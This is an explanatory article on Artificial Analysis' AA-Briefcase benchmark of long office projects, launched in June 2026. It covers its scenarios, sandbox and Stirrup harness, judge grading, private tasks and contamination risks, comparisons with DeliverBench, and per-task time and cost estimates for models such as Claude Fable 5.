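# The AA-Briefcase benchmark and Claude Fable 5's lead at its launch in June 2026

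## What AA-Briefcase is and why it was made

AA-Briefcase tests how well AI models carry out long office projects. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published it on 18 June 2026 with a first ranking, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came top. The benchmark's 91 tasks belong to four simulated projects, each several weeks long. For each task, a model has to produce the kind of file that an analyst or product manager would give to a superior, such as a financial model or a board presentation. It has to find the facts in a disorderly collection of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data exports.

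Fable 5 ranked first but was still far from doing the work properly. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Fable 5 met all the grading criteria on only 3% of the tasks, and that no model met more than half of the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. The Decoder's short news report on the launch, *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, opened with the 3% figure. This measure is strict, since one missed criterion is enough to exclude a task. But a ranking alone would hide how far the leading model fell short, because it only shows how the models compare with each other.

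### The company and who pays it

Artificial Analysis began as a side project. In 2023 Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant, was building a research assistant for lawyers and found that at every step he had to work out which model was good enough. As he recalls in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with both founders, hardly anyone was comparing models independently, let alone weighing their quality against their speed and price. He and George Cameron, who came from strategy consulting, built a website to do so and launched it in January 2024. Two years later they had just over 20 staff. Artificial Analysis now has its headquarters in San Francisco and says it has tested more than 500 models. Its backers include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

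The company runs the tests itself because developers' own figures are hard to compare. Hill-Smith gives the example of Google, which wanted its Gemini 1.0 Ultra to outscore OpenAI's GPT-4 on a widely used knowledge test, and managed it by giving the model 32 worked examples in every subject.

The website is free to read, and the company's income comes from two groups of customers. Businesses that need help choosing AI products buy reports, data and advice. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription at $417 a month per seat, with negotiated prices for large organizations. Companies that build AI pay Artificial Analysis to run private benchmarks for them.

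Some of the developers in the AA-Briefcase ranking may well belong to that second group. Artificial Analysis offers its testing to "AI platform & technology providers" in *Advisory & Custom Benchmarking Services*. On its page for enterprises, it invites "model labs looking for private benchmarking and launch support" to get in touch, but doesn't name any lab that has done so. Its stated policy is that providers of AI models cannot pay for results, changes of method or a place on the website.

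Developers often lend the company a model before releasing it publicly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A developer could in principle lend a better model than the one it later sells. Hill-Smith describes a "mystery shopper" policy to guard against this, in which staff rerun the tests from accounts that the developer cannot trace to the company. The policy does not address the company's own temptation to keep a client happy. Outsiders have to rely on the company's word about that, especially with AA-Briefcase, because its scored tasks are private and nobody else can rerun them.

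### Terms the reader will need

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed grading rules, so every model takes the same test. AA-Briefcase tests models as agents, which work in a loop, whereas an ordinary chatbot exchange can end after one reply. In each pass through the loop, called a turn, the model issues a command, such as opening a spreadsheet or running a calculation, then receives the result and chooses the next step. Because the model only produces text, it needs software, called a harness, to execute its commands and collect the files it makes. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, for every model and has published the code. Using one harness keeps the comparison even, though a model might do better or worse in a different one.

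Models read and write in tokens, which are roughly short words or pieces of longer ones. Developers usually charge by the token, so the count shows both how much a model wrote and what it cost. Much of the output can be reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Users can adjust the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, which is usually low, medium, high, xhigh or max.

A model's AA-Briefcase rating varies considerably with its effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the same model ratings of 1720 at max, 1693 at xhigh and 1606 at high. In Artificial Analysis' (2026) general set of tests, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at low and 66 at max, but used eleven times as many output tokens at max. Rankings therefore print the setting after the model's name, as in "Claude Opus 4.8 (max)".

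A judge is a language model that grades work. Judges make it practical to grade long reports and slide decks in bulk, but any errors or biases they have can affect the grades.

### Why the older tests were no longer enough

For years the standard way to compare language models was to count how many questions with known answers each got right. Once the best models get nearly all of them right, the test is saturated and can no longer show that a new model is much better than its rivals. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article that discloses Ng's investment in the company, gives scores from around the start of 2026: Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

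High scores of this kind do not always come from greater ability. The same article mentions contamination, in which test questions and answers end up in the text that developers train a model on. Hill-Smith worries more that developers will work to improve whatever a popular benchmark measures, and that the score can then rise faster than the model's general usefulness. This problem is subtler and arguably harder to prevent, since it involves no cheating. He gives the example of competition mathematics. Models had become exceptional at it by early 2026, but it has only some bearing on what people use them for.

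The company's own record of dropped tests shows how quickly this happened. Its main product is the Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks into one number, and Hill-Smith said in the interview that almost every new model would max out the first version, from 2024. The version history that Artificial Analysis keeps shows the pace picking up from there:

- In January 2026 MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench left the index. With harder tests in their place, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, as VentureBeat reported.
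- On 16 June, two days before AA-Briefcase appeared, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it no longer separated the best models.
- On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as saturated. AA-Briefcase entered the index in the same update, with 15% of the weight.
- In October four more tests went, among them Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields.

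Saturation does not explain every item on that list. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 38.3% when the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* later put Fable 5 at 55.5%, a fast rise that still left much room for improvement. The company replaced that test with a refined selection of 1,000 questions. Two question-and-answer tests still make up a quarter of the index, though the balance has shifted away from such tests. Artificial Analysis said it made the September changes to reduce saturation, bring tasks closer to real problems, and use more private test sets, which developers cannot tune their models to. AA-Briefcase fits all three aims, and the company keeps the benchmark's instructions, input files and grading criteria private.

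Hard, private questions would have dealt with saturation and contamination, but AA-Briefcase took a different form because people had begun to use models differently. In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) already described developers as turning to agents that use tools over many steps. Tests of office work existed by then, and the best known was OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. But the tasks in these tests were self-contained. The agent got a request with its materials, produced a document, and moved on to an unrelated task.

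Artificial Analysis said it wanted AA-Briefcase to go beyond "single, disconnected prompts" to projects in which tasks build on one another and share a background. In office work, a request in the fourth week of a project may depend on a decision from the second week that one person announced in a chat message and another contradicted in an email. Artificial Analysis had people with experience at companies such as Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group write the tasks over several months. It also wanted to catch work that looks polished but is wrong, so the benchmark uses more than one kind of grade.

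### The procedure from start to finish

For each task, the model gets written instructions and a computer workspace with no internet connection, which holds the project's shared files and that week's documents. It uses Stirrup to search the files, run code and build its documents, and has at most 500 turns to submit them or give the task up as impossible. Judges grade the submission in three ways. They check it against a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, then make two comparisons with another model's submission for the same task, one on analysis and one on presentation. Each verdict is decided by one judge, drawn from a panel of three Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Artificial Analysis combines the three grades into one Elo rating, a relative score in which the gap between two models corresponds to an expected win rate. GPT-5.5 at medium effort is fixed at 1000.

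The agent does each task in a fresh run and never sees its own earlier submissions. When a later task needs the results of an earlier one, every model may get the same standard version of them. This makes the comparison fairer, because a model's mistakes in the first week do not carry through the rest of the project. But it does not quite fit the benchmark's stated purpose. The weeks are linked only through the files, not the agent's memory, and the agent does not have to deal with the consequences of its own earlier work, which is one of the real difficulties of a long project.

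Artificial Analysis has publicly released a fifth project, about due diligence on a company, which does not count towards the ranking. The scale of the ratings has changed slightly since the launch because the live ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, uses a newer method of fitting them, so ratings from June and December are not strictly comparable.

### The developers in the ranking

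Anthropic makes the Claude models, including the Fable, Opus and Sonnet lines. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took the first two places at launch, although Fable 5 was by then unavailable to users. OpenAI makes the GPT models. GPT-5.5 came fourth in June, and GPT-6 Astra followed later in the year. Google's main family is Gemini, whose models did worse on AA-Briefcase at launch than expected from their general scores. Meta develops the Muse models and had become the third-ranked developer on the Intelligence Index by September.

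The other five are Chinese companies, best known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Artificial Analysis doesn't call these models "open source" because many have licences too restrictive for that term. Z.ai makes the GLM family, and its GLM-5.2 was a surprise in the first ranking, placing third, ahead of every model from OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek became widely known around the start of 2025 with its V3 and R1 models, and by the launch of AA-Briefcase it offered V4 Pro and the very cheap V4 Flash. MiniMax's M3 did better on AA-Briefcase than on the general index. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba makes the Qwen models, which it publishes in many sizes.

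## The projects, their files and their tasks

The four private projects cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy in heavy industry. Artificial Analysis calls each one a scenario, meaning a simulated project with its own company, documents and sequence of assignments. The 91 tasks average about 23 per scenario. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every week of a scenario has two to five tasks. The diagram in the launch article shows six weeks. If all four scenarios are that long, they average just under four tasks a week.

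For each task, the agent gets an overview of the whole project, an overview of the current week, and the task itself, with the exact names of the files it must hand in. The two overviews give the agent some of the context an employee would already have by that stage. Artificial Analysis mentions financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups among the deliverables. The live ranking breaks down the results by file type, with categories for Excel, PowerPoint, PDF, Word and everything else.

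The task writers drew on problems from their own careers, which Artificial Analysis says were in data science, product management and corporate strategy. Those fields match three of the scenarios well. Banking operations has no obvious counterpart, although a former consultant may easily have worked for banks. The launch article doesn't say how many people wrote the tasks or how they checked each other's work, which would be useful to know because outsiders cannot read the tasks.

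### The source pool

The agent can copy files from the project's shared folder and from the current week's folder but cannot change the originals. The documents include emails, Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts, market research, standards documents, board materials and app-store pages.

Some of this material is real, some is synthetic, and some is what Artificial Analysis calls "augmented", which presumably means altered or extended real documents. The mixture makes sense because real documents have a messiness that is hard to invent, but few companies would hand over their internal emails, and a real archive is unlikely to contain the evidence for 91 gradable tasks.

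The company's figures for the number of files are slightly inconsistent. Its launch article gives a total of "nearly 2,000 source files" but elsewhere mentions "thousands" of input files, in one sentence apparently for each project. The lower figure is the better one to use because it is the only specific total. That averages just under 500 files per project, which fits the company's statement that a task involves hundreds of input files.

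The pool also has more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, counted separately from the files. They far outnumber the files, so most of them must be grouped inside export files. Artificial Analysis still uses the phrase "thousands of input files" on its live page. "Thousands" would be true of the messages, and might be true of the files if a shared file were counted once for every task that uses it.

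The number of messages may matter more for the agent than the number of files. A single Slack export could contain thousands of messages, so the agent would still have to search within the file after finding the right one. Most of the files are probably irrelevant to any one task, though models did worse on criteria that required combining more of them.

The files also contain deliberate contradictions. For example, a spreadsheet might give a customer count, and someone might mention in a later chat message that the finance team has corrected it. An agent that searches for the figure by name will find the spreadsheet but may miss the message, which might use different words. To get the task right, it has to find both sources, notice that they conflict, and work out from dates or job titles which one to trust. Unlike an employee, the agent can't ask anyone which figure is right, and it is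 instructed to record its assumptions when it submits the work. The test is fair only if the files contain enough information to resolve the contradiction.

### In what sense the work is long

Artificial Analysis describes the projects as "long-horizon", a term researchers use in more than one way. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents for professional work, describes long-horizon research as the study of how agents track their progress over an extended run and handle choices whose consequences appear only later. It also mentions the best-known measure of length, in which the evaluation organization METR rates a task by how long human experts need to complete it.

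AA-Briefcase is hard to place on METR's scale because Artificial Analysis has not published human working times for the tasks, though some might well take a person days. The leading models at launch typically took about 20 minutes per task, which is long for a chatbot. The weeks are part of the fictional scenario, and the agent never works through even one of them, let alone six.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents on running a simulated business, distinguishes tests that end when the agent reaches a goal from tests that keep going. AA-Briefcase is the first kind, since every task ends with a submission. The paper argues that such tests cannot show whether an agent tracks dependencies across hundreds of smaller tasks, recovers from unexpected failures, or learns from its own history. This criticism is a little too broad for AA-Briefcase, because an agent can make a mistake early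 in a task, such as misreading a column of data, then notice and repair it before submitting. It can't do so across tasks, because each run starts afresh.

Every model may receive standard versions of earlier work, which Artificial Analysis calls base-case files. Besides making the comparison fairer, these files help a judge assess each week's work separately. Suppose a board presentation in the third week depends on a forecast from the second. If one model had started from its own faulty forecast and the other from a good one, a judge comparing the presentations could not tell whether the better one was better because of the third week's work or the second's.

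Running each task separately also makes the 91 results more informative. In a continuous project, one bad mistake in the first week could spoil 20 later tasks, and the score would count that mistake each time. The company can also rerun a single task without repeating the whole project.

As a result, the benchmark doesn't measure how mistakes build up. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of long command-line tasks, cites research in which models that seemed strong on short runs accumulated errors over long ones. A model with a high AA-Briefcase rating could still have that weakness. The reference files do test whether a model can pick up work that somebody else began, which offices also need.

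Both the launch article and the live page say that models "currently" work in independent runs. The wording allows for a continuous version later, but version 1.1 changed only how the company fits the ratings.

### DeliverBench and inherited work

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) took the opposite approach. It has 150 tasks across 11 projects, which the team reconstructed from real materials with the help of 13 experts in fields that include finance, law, auditing and drug safety. The agent keeps the same workspace and session throughout a project. Later tasks use whatever files it produced earlier, and nobody replaces the bad ones.

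In one project, the agent works for a team that is refinancing a digital infrastructure business. It starts with due diligence on earnings, permits, the condition of the assets, and tax. It then uses its findings to propose financing terms, enters the terms into a financial model, revises the model into two scenarios, and assembles documents for signing. Simulated lenders ask questions about the documents the agent has sent them. If the agent overlooks an unresolved permit during due diligence and never goes back to it, the omission can carry through to the signing documents.

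| | AA-Briefcase | DeliverBench |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 11 |
| Tasks | 91 | 150 |
| Input files | Nearly 2,000 | 661 |
| Start of a later task | Fresh run, with reference files where needed | Same session, with the agent's own earlier files |
| New material during a run | None | 2 to 15 later releases per project, and client feedback |
| Harness | Stirrup for every model | Various command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex |

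Liu and colleagues give each agent two scores out of 100. The process score is the average of the marks each task receives at the time of submission. The final score depends on whether each file in the client's final package is sound, whether the files agree with each other, and whether the client can use the package as a whole. Certain faults set the final score to zero.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with a process score of 79.8 and a final score of 65.0. GPT-5.6 Sol was close behind on the final score, at 63.7, and took about two hours per project, compared with ten and a half for Opus 5. All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the separate tasks. The drop could be much larger on a single project. In one on financial due diligence, Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the tasks but scored 54.6 on the package.

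The individual failures resemble ordinary office mistakes. In the same due diligence project, the client corrected a payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM-5.2 wrote the new figure in its change note but left the old one in the schedule, so the calculations still used it. In a home design project, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash recorded the client's wish to remove a dressing table but still listed keeping it as a current decision.

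Agents sometimes repaired their own work too. In a forensic investigation, Opus 5 scored zero on the second task because it had not submitted a required workbook. During the third task, it noticed the omission and rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 rows of transactions. It had the highest final score on that project. AA-Briefcase would record the failure on the second task but give the agent no opportunity to make up for it.

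The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop of 11 to 18 points comes from inherited mistakes, so the drop can't be taken as a measure of what AA-Briefcase leaves out. The process and final scores apply different criteria to different versions of the files, and the final criteria include agreement between files, which a single task may barely test. Isolating the effect of inheritance would require running the same projects again with reference files in place of the agent's own, which Liu and colleagues did not do. On the refinancing project, every system already did badly on the separate tasks, with process scores between 35 and 51.

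The scores are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Each system has one reported result per project, and the models ran in different harnesses, so each score reflects both the model and its harness. A single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged all the work. It agreed with human experts on 93% of 478 decisions, but those decisions covered only one system's work on three projects. Even so, the preserved files show agents failing to carry a correction through their own earlier work. AA-Briefcase cannot test this because its runs are separate.

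### Why the tasks are private

What happened to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems, is a good reason to keep AA-Briefcase's tasks private. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every leading model tested could reproduce the original solution or specific wording for some of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do so from little more than a problem's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and called for more benchmarks with privately written tasks.

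Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test private only stops a model from learning the test items themselves in training. The model may still have read the documents the items are based on, or learned how the events in them turned out. It may also have been trained on many items with the same pattern, or it may find the answers while taking the test.

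Some documents in the source pool are real, so a model may have seen a published standard or an app-store page in training, though this probably helps only a little. Angulo and colleagues recommend guarding against this with questions that require several sources, and AA-Briefcase has many of them. Training on similar material is harder to rule out, because a developer can invent any number of office projects with contradictory emails. Some of the resulting skill would be real, but some might apply only to this type of test. Angulo and colleagues suggest checking for this by changing names and numbers in the tasks and seeing whether scores stay the same, but the published method for AA-Briefcase doesn't include such a check. Agents have no internet connection, which should prevent them from looking up answers during a run.

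*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that a private test can also leak when the tester reaches a model through its developer's online service. To test a model such as Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis has to send it the instructions and the contents of any files it opens. It also has to send the rubric to the judges, which are Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Three of the developers in the ranking may therefore handle both the questions and the marking scheme on their own servers. That doesn't mean they train on this material, but the secrecy of the tasks depends partly on the developers' data policies and on whether they follow them.

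Private benchmarks also have a drawback for outsiders. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), a critique of current testing practice, objects that they leave the owner in sole control of access, updates and scoring. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes hiding the test items, which protects a benchmark, from hiding the procedure, which makes the benchmark easier for interested parties to influence. Artificial Analysis is open about its procedure and has published the agent's instructions, the rubric-grading prompt, the judges' names, the rating formula and the harness code. *The Benchmark Ceiling* also calls for independence from the companies under test, and Artificial Analysis is weaker on this point because it sells services to AI developers.

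FrontierMath, another private test, shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI paid for the development of its very hard mathematics problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and that it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. There is no sign of a similar arrangement behind AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis presents as its own work.

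Some of the tasks may also be faulty. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 18.8% of the 138, the tests checked for features that the problem description had never mentioned. Some of AA-Briefcase's requirements are deliberately hidden in its files, so it is especially important that a careful reader could find them. The 31 tasks on which no model at launch met more than half of the criteria may be the hardest, or some of them may have criteria that nobody could infer from the files.

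Because outsiders cannot inspect the 91 private tasks, Artificial Analysis has made a due diligence project public as AA-Briefcase Lite, which anyone can download to examine the structure of the tasks and the grading. Vague or unfair criteria in that project would be a reason to worry about the criteria in the private ones. But the company chose the sample itself, so even if the sample is good, readers cannot tell from it how many of the private tasks have faults. An outside reviewer could estimate that number by reading a random selection of them under a confidentiality agreement.

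## How an agent completes a task, and what that takes in time and money

An AA-Briefcase run begins with a written prompt and ends when the agent hands in its files, gives up, or uses all 500 turns. No person takes part in between. Artificial Analysis has published the prompt, except for the private details of each task, so outsiders can follow the procedure.

### The prompt and the sandbox

Artificial Analysis first tells the agent that it is doing one task in a simulated workplace project, has up to 500 steps, and cannot talk to the user. A second, longer message describes the computer, the project, the week and the task. The agent must save each required file directly in its home folder under the exact name given. Artificial Analysis doesn't specify the penalty for a wrong name in AA-Briefcase, but in Harvey LAB-AA, its test of legal work, a file with nearly the right name counts as missing.

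Much of the longer message deals with quirks of the computer that are unrelated to office work. For example, every command starts afresh, so an agent that moves into a folder with one command and creates a file with the next will put the file in the wrong place. The message also describes the errors that a blocked internet connection produces, and tells the agent not to retry or try to get around the block. These warnings probably make the test fairer, because without them a model could waste many turns on computer problems and look worse at analysis than it is.

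The computer is a Linux sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run code without affecting anything outside. It comes with Python and many tools for office documents, including LibreOffice, a free office suite, and Tesseract, which extracts text from scanned pages. The agent cannot download anything, so it has to work with what is already installed. The original project files are read-only, so the agent cannot overwrite them.

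The agent does nearly all of its work with a single tool that runs commands and code. It can't click around in Excel, so it makes a spreadsheet by writing a program that creates one, and it finds a remark in thousands of Slack messages by writing a search. The tool stops any command that takes longer than 20 minutes. Models that accept images also get a tool for viewing them, so they can turn a finished slide into a picture and check how it looks.

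Suppose the task is to forecast customer numbers. The agent might spend its first few turns listing the folders and searching for the word "customers". It opens a spreadsheet with last year's figures, then finds a chat message that corrects one of them. It writes a program to calculate the forecast and build the workbook, runs it, gets an error, and fixes the program. Then it reopens the workbook, checks the totals, and submits it. Each of these steps takes at least one turn, and building a board presentation takes many more turns.

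### When the history gets too long

A language model keeps no record of earlier turns, so on each turn the harness resends the prompt, together with the commands the model has issued and the results it has received. This history grows throughout the run, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is 1 million tokens for Anthropic's recent models.

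Stirrup deals with this by having the model summarize its work when the window begins to fill up. Artificial Analysis also uses Stirrup for GDPval-AA, its version of OpenAI's GDPval, and gives the exact rule there. When a turn ends with more than 70% of the window full, the model writes a summary of the task, the finished work, the current files and the remaining steps. Stirrup then deletes the earlier turns and continues with the original prompt and the summary. If the history is too long for the model to summarize, Stirrup removes earlier turns until it fits. AA-Briefcase probably follows the same rule, but its description doesn't give a threshold.

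The rule could put models with small windows at a disadvantage. A model with a window of 1 million tokens would write its first summary after 700,000 tokens, while one with a window of 200,000 would do so after 140,000. Each summary could omit a detail, such as the chat message that corrected a customer count. The source files remain in the sandbox, so the agent can reread the message, but only if its context still indicates that there is something to look for. This is arguably a fair part of the test, since users of the model would face the same limit. Artificial Analysis doesn't apply the rule in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work that it runs with a different harness. There, the agent always sees its full history.

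### Handing in the work

To submit, the agent calls a finish tool with a short summary and the location of each file. The tool checks that the files exist and are not folders. Judges do not grade anything that the agent leaves out of this call. The agent gets no feedback or second attempt.

The agent can instead call a tool to abandon the task, giving a reason. Artificial Analysis reserves this for tasks that are impossible because of missing inputs, missing software or an incoherent request, and tells the agent not to use it "to escape difficulty". The agent could find it hard to tell impossible tasks from difficult ones, because the benchmark is full of deliberate contradictions, and when two sources conflict the agent has to pick one and carry on.

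The agent should then record the assumption in its closing summary. But according to the published grading instructions, a judge checking the rubric receives the task, the criterion and the contents of the submitted files. The instructions don't mention the summary, so an agent that explains a choice only there may get no credit for the explanation. It would do better to put the assumption in the deliverable as well, where a real client would also look for it.

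The limit of 500 turns is far more than most agents need. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 55 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 averaged 103 at max effort, so the limit probably matters mainly for agents that get stuck repeating themselves. Artificial Analysis allows half as many turns on GDPval-AA.

Each model attempts each task only once. The company's usual settings for reasoning models include some randomness in word choice, so a second attempt could take different steps and get a different result. Averaging over 91 tasks reduces the effect of luck on the overall rating, but a model's result on any one task is weak evidence of its ability.

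### How much depends on the harness

Artificial Analysis released its Stirrup framework in December 2025 for anyone to use. In *Stirrup* (2025), the company argued that many existing frameworks force a model through a fixed sequence of steps, which can make its work worse. Stirrup lets the model choose its own approach. The company first studied leading agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and adopted some of their methods for managing long histories and designing tools. Artificial Analysis' documentation, *Stirrup*, lists web search as a default tool, but AA-Briefcase leaves it out.

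Every model runs in Stirrup, but the harness may still give some models an advantage, because a model may work better with the tools and instructions its developer trained it on. Like Claude Code, Stirrup lets the model decide how to approach a task, which might suit Claude models but might equally suit any strong model.

Research on other benchmarks suggests that the model usually matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the separate effects of model and harness across many tests. The best and worst models differed by 0.451 in raw score, while the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.087, about a fifth as much. But the calculation treats each harness as having the same effect on every model, so it cannot detect a harness that helps one model and hurts another, which would distort a ranking.

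There is good evidence that a harness can help some models more than others. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was consistently better. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in one harness than in another, but which harness was better varied from model to model. A model can also do better in its own developer's harness. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex than in a plain command-line harness, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5.

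How much the choice of harness changes a ranking depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where changing the harness could substantially change which models came out best. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. AA-Briefcase could fall anywhere between the two. Artificial Analysis could find out by running a few leading models on the private tasks in a second harness.

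Strong models may be less sensitive to the harness, but this seems to depend on the measure. When *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran models in seven harnesses, stronger models varied less in the share of tasks on which they earned at least 80% of the credit (a correlation of -0.73). For the share with full credit, variation was hardly related to model strength (+0.16). Claude Fable 5's 3% on AA-Briefcase is a full-credit share, and it might well change in another harness.

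Some apparent harness effects come from poor setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Other apparent effects may be due to chance, because people comparing harnesses often don't check whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same test does.

Harnesses can affect token use much more than scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. AA-Briefcase's time and cost figures may therefore carry over to other software even less well than its ratings do.

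With some newer Claude models, a different Claude model may do part of the work. Anthropic can redirect requests that its safety filters flag, and Artificial Analysis leaves this fallback on. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens across the Intelligence Index. The ranking marks such entries "Default Fallback".

### Turns, tokens and minutes

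At launch, Fable 5 averaged 139,000 output tokens per task, including its reasoning. That is roughly the length of a long novel, though most of it does not appear in the deliverable. Gemini 3.5 Flash used 146,000 tokens and about 88 turns, but its rating was about 720 points lower. Artificial Analysis found no strong correlation between the number of turns and performance. Among the leading models, better results generally took more tokens. Further down the ranking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did better than similar models while using fewer tokens.

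Gemini 3.5 Flash ran far more scripts and calculations than most models. Long runs like this could come from thorough checking or repeated failed attempts, and the number of turns doesn't show which.

Artificial Analysis (2026) estimates the time per task by dividing a model's output tokens by its typical speed and adding the time its commands took to run. While Fable 5 was available, it produced about 91 tokens per second. At that speed, 139,000 tokens take about 25.5 minutes. Commands took another 3.1 minutes, for a total of about 28.5 minutes. A full run of 91 tasks would take about 43 hours if the agent did them one after another, but the tasks are independent, so many can run at once.

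Running commands took only about 12% of the time on average across models, so faster sandboxes would save little time. A user in a hurry would gain more from a model that writes faster or reasons less.

Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes by the same method, GLM-5.2 took 16.3, and GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort took 11. These figures date from 24 June. The launch article, published six days earlier, gave about 24 minutes for Opus 4.8 and about 20 for GLM-5.2. The most likely reason for the difference is that Artificial Analysis changed the typical speeds it used, which it can do without running the tasks again. The launch article defines its times as generation time plus command time, although it calls them "wall-clock", which suggests they were measured directly.

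This would explain why GLM-5.2's figure moved so much more than Opus 4.8's. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so many companies can host it, and they run it at different speeds. On its live page, Artificial Analysis uses either the speed of the developer's own service or the median across providers. If several fast providers began offering GLM-5.2 that week, its time would fall even though the model did the same work. Small differences in time between models are therefore not worth much attention.

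Later models took longer. Opus 5 averaged 36.2 minutes at max effort, about 50% more than Opus 4.8, mainly because it took nearly twice as many turns. Its average turn was shorter, at about 21 seconds compared with 26 for Opus 4.8.

### Why an agent costs so much to run

At launch, Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, nearly 800 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost about $0.04. The table shows four of the leading models, with the times from 24 June.

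| Model | Rating, June 2026 | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Cost of all 91 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1587 | 28.5 | $31.00 | $2,821 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | About 1356 | 23 | $10.40 | $946 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 1261 | 16.3 | $2.40 | $218 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1159 | 11 | $3.68 | $335 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash could do all 91 tasks for less than $4. These totals appear to cover only the model under test, so grading would cost extra.

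Most of Fable 5's cost comes from input tokens. At launch, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. At that price, 139,000 output tokens cost $6.95, or 22% of the $31 total. Input accounted for the other $24 or so.

The input is expensive because the model rereads the history on every turn. If an agent takes 60 turns and adds 5,000 tokens to the history each time, the history ends up 300,000 tokens long. But the model reads the first 5,000 tokens 60 times, the next 5,000 tokens 59 times, and so on, for a total of 9.15 million input tokens. At $10 per million, that would cost $91.50.

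Developers reduce this cost with caching, which stores the results of processing a piece of text so that the model can reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. For Fable 5, Anthropic charged $12.50 per million tokens to store new text and $1 per million to read it back. In the imaginary run, the agent would store 300,000 tokens for $3.75 and read back 8.85 million for $8.85. Total input cost would fall from $91.50 to $12.60, although rereading would still cost more than twice as much as the new text.

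The cache doesn't always work. Claude Sonnet 5's standard price, for instance, covers five minutes of storage. If an agent waits longer than that for a slow calculation, the user may have to pay for the agent's whole history again. The cost of a run therefore depends on the hit rate, the share of input that the model reads from the cache.

Artificial Analysis estimates cost by combining the token counts from its tests with the hit rate it typically measures for each model, so its cost estimates, like its time estimates, can change without a new run. In July it gave Fable 5's cost as $22.30 per task, 28% less than at launch, without explaining the difference. If the output still cost $6.95, the cost of the input must have fallen from about $24 to about $15, or 36%. A rise in the hit rate from 80% to 90% could account for a drop of about that size. With all other input charged at the storage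 price, it would lower the average price of input from $3.30 to $2.15 per million tokens. The real hit rates may have been different.

In September, Anthropic cut the price of reading from the cache to $0.25 per million tokens for Fable 5.1. That would lower the cost of rereading in the imaginary run from $8.85 to about $2.21. Even so, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, because it used about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

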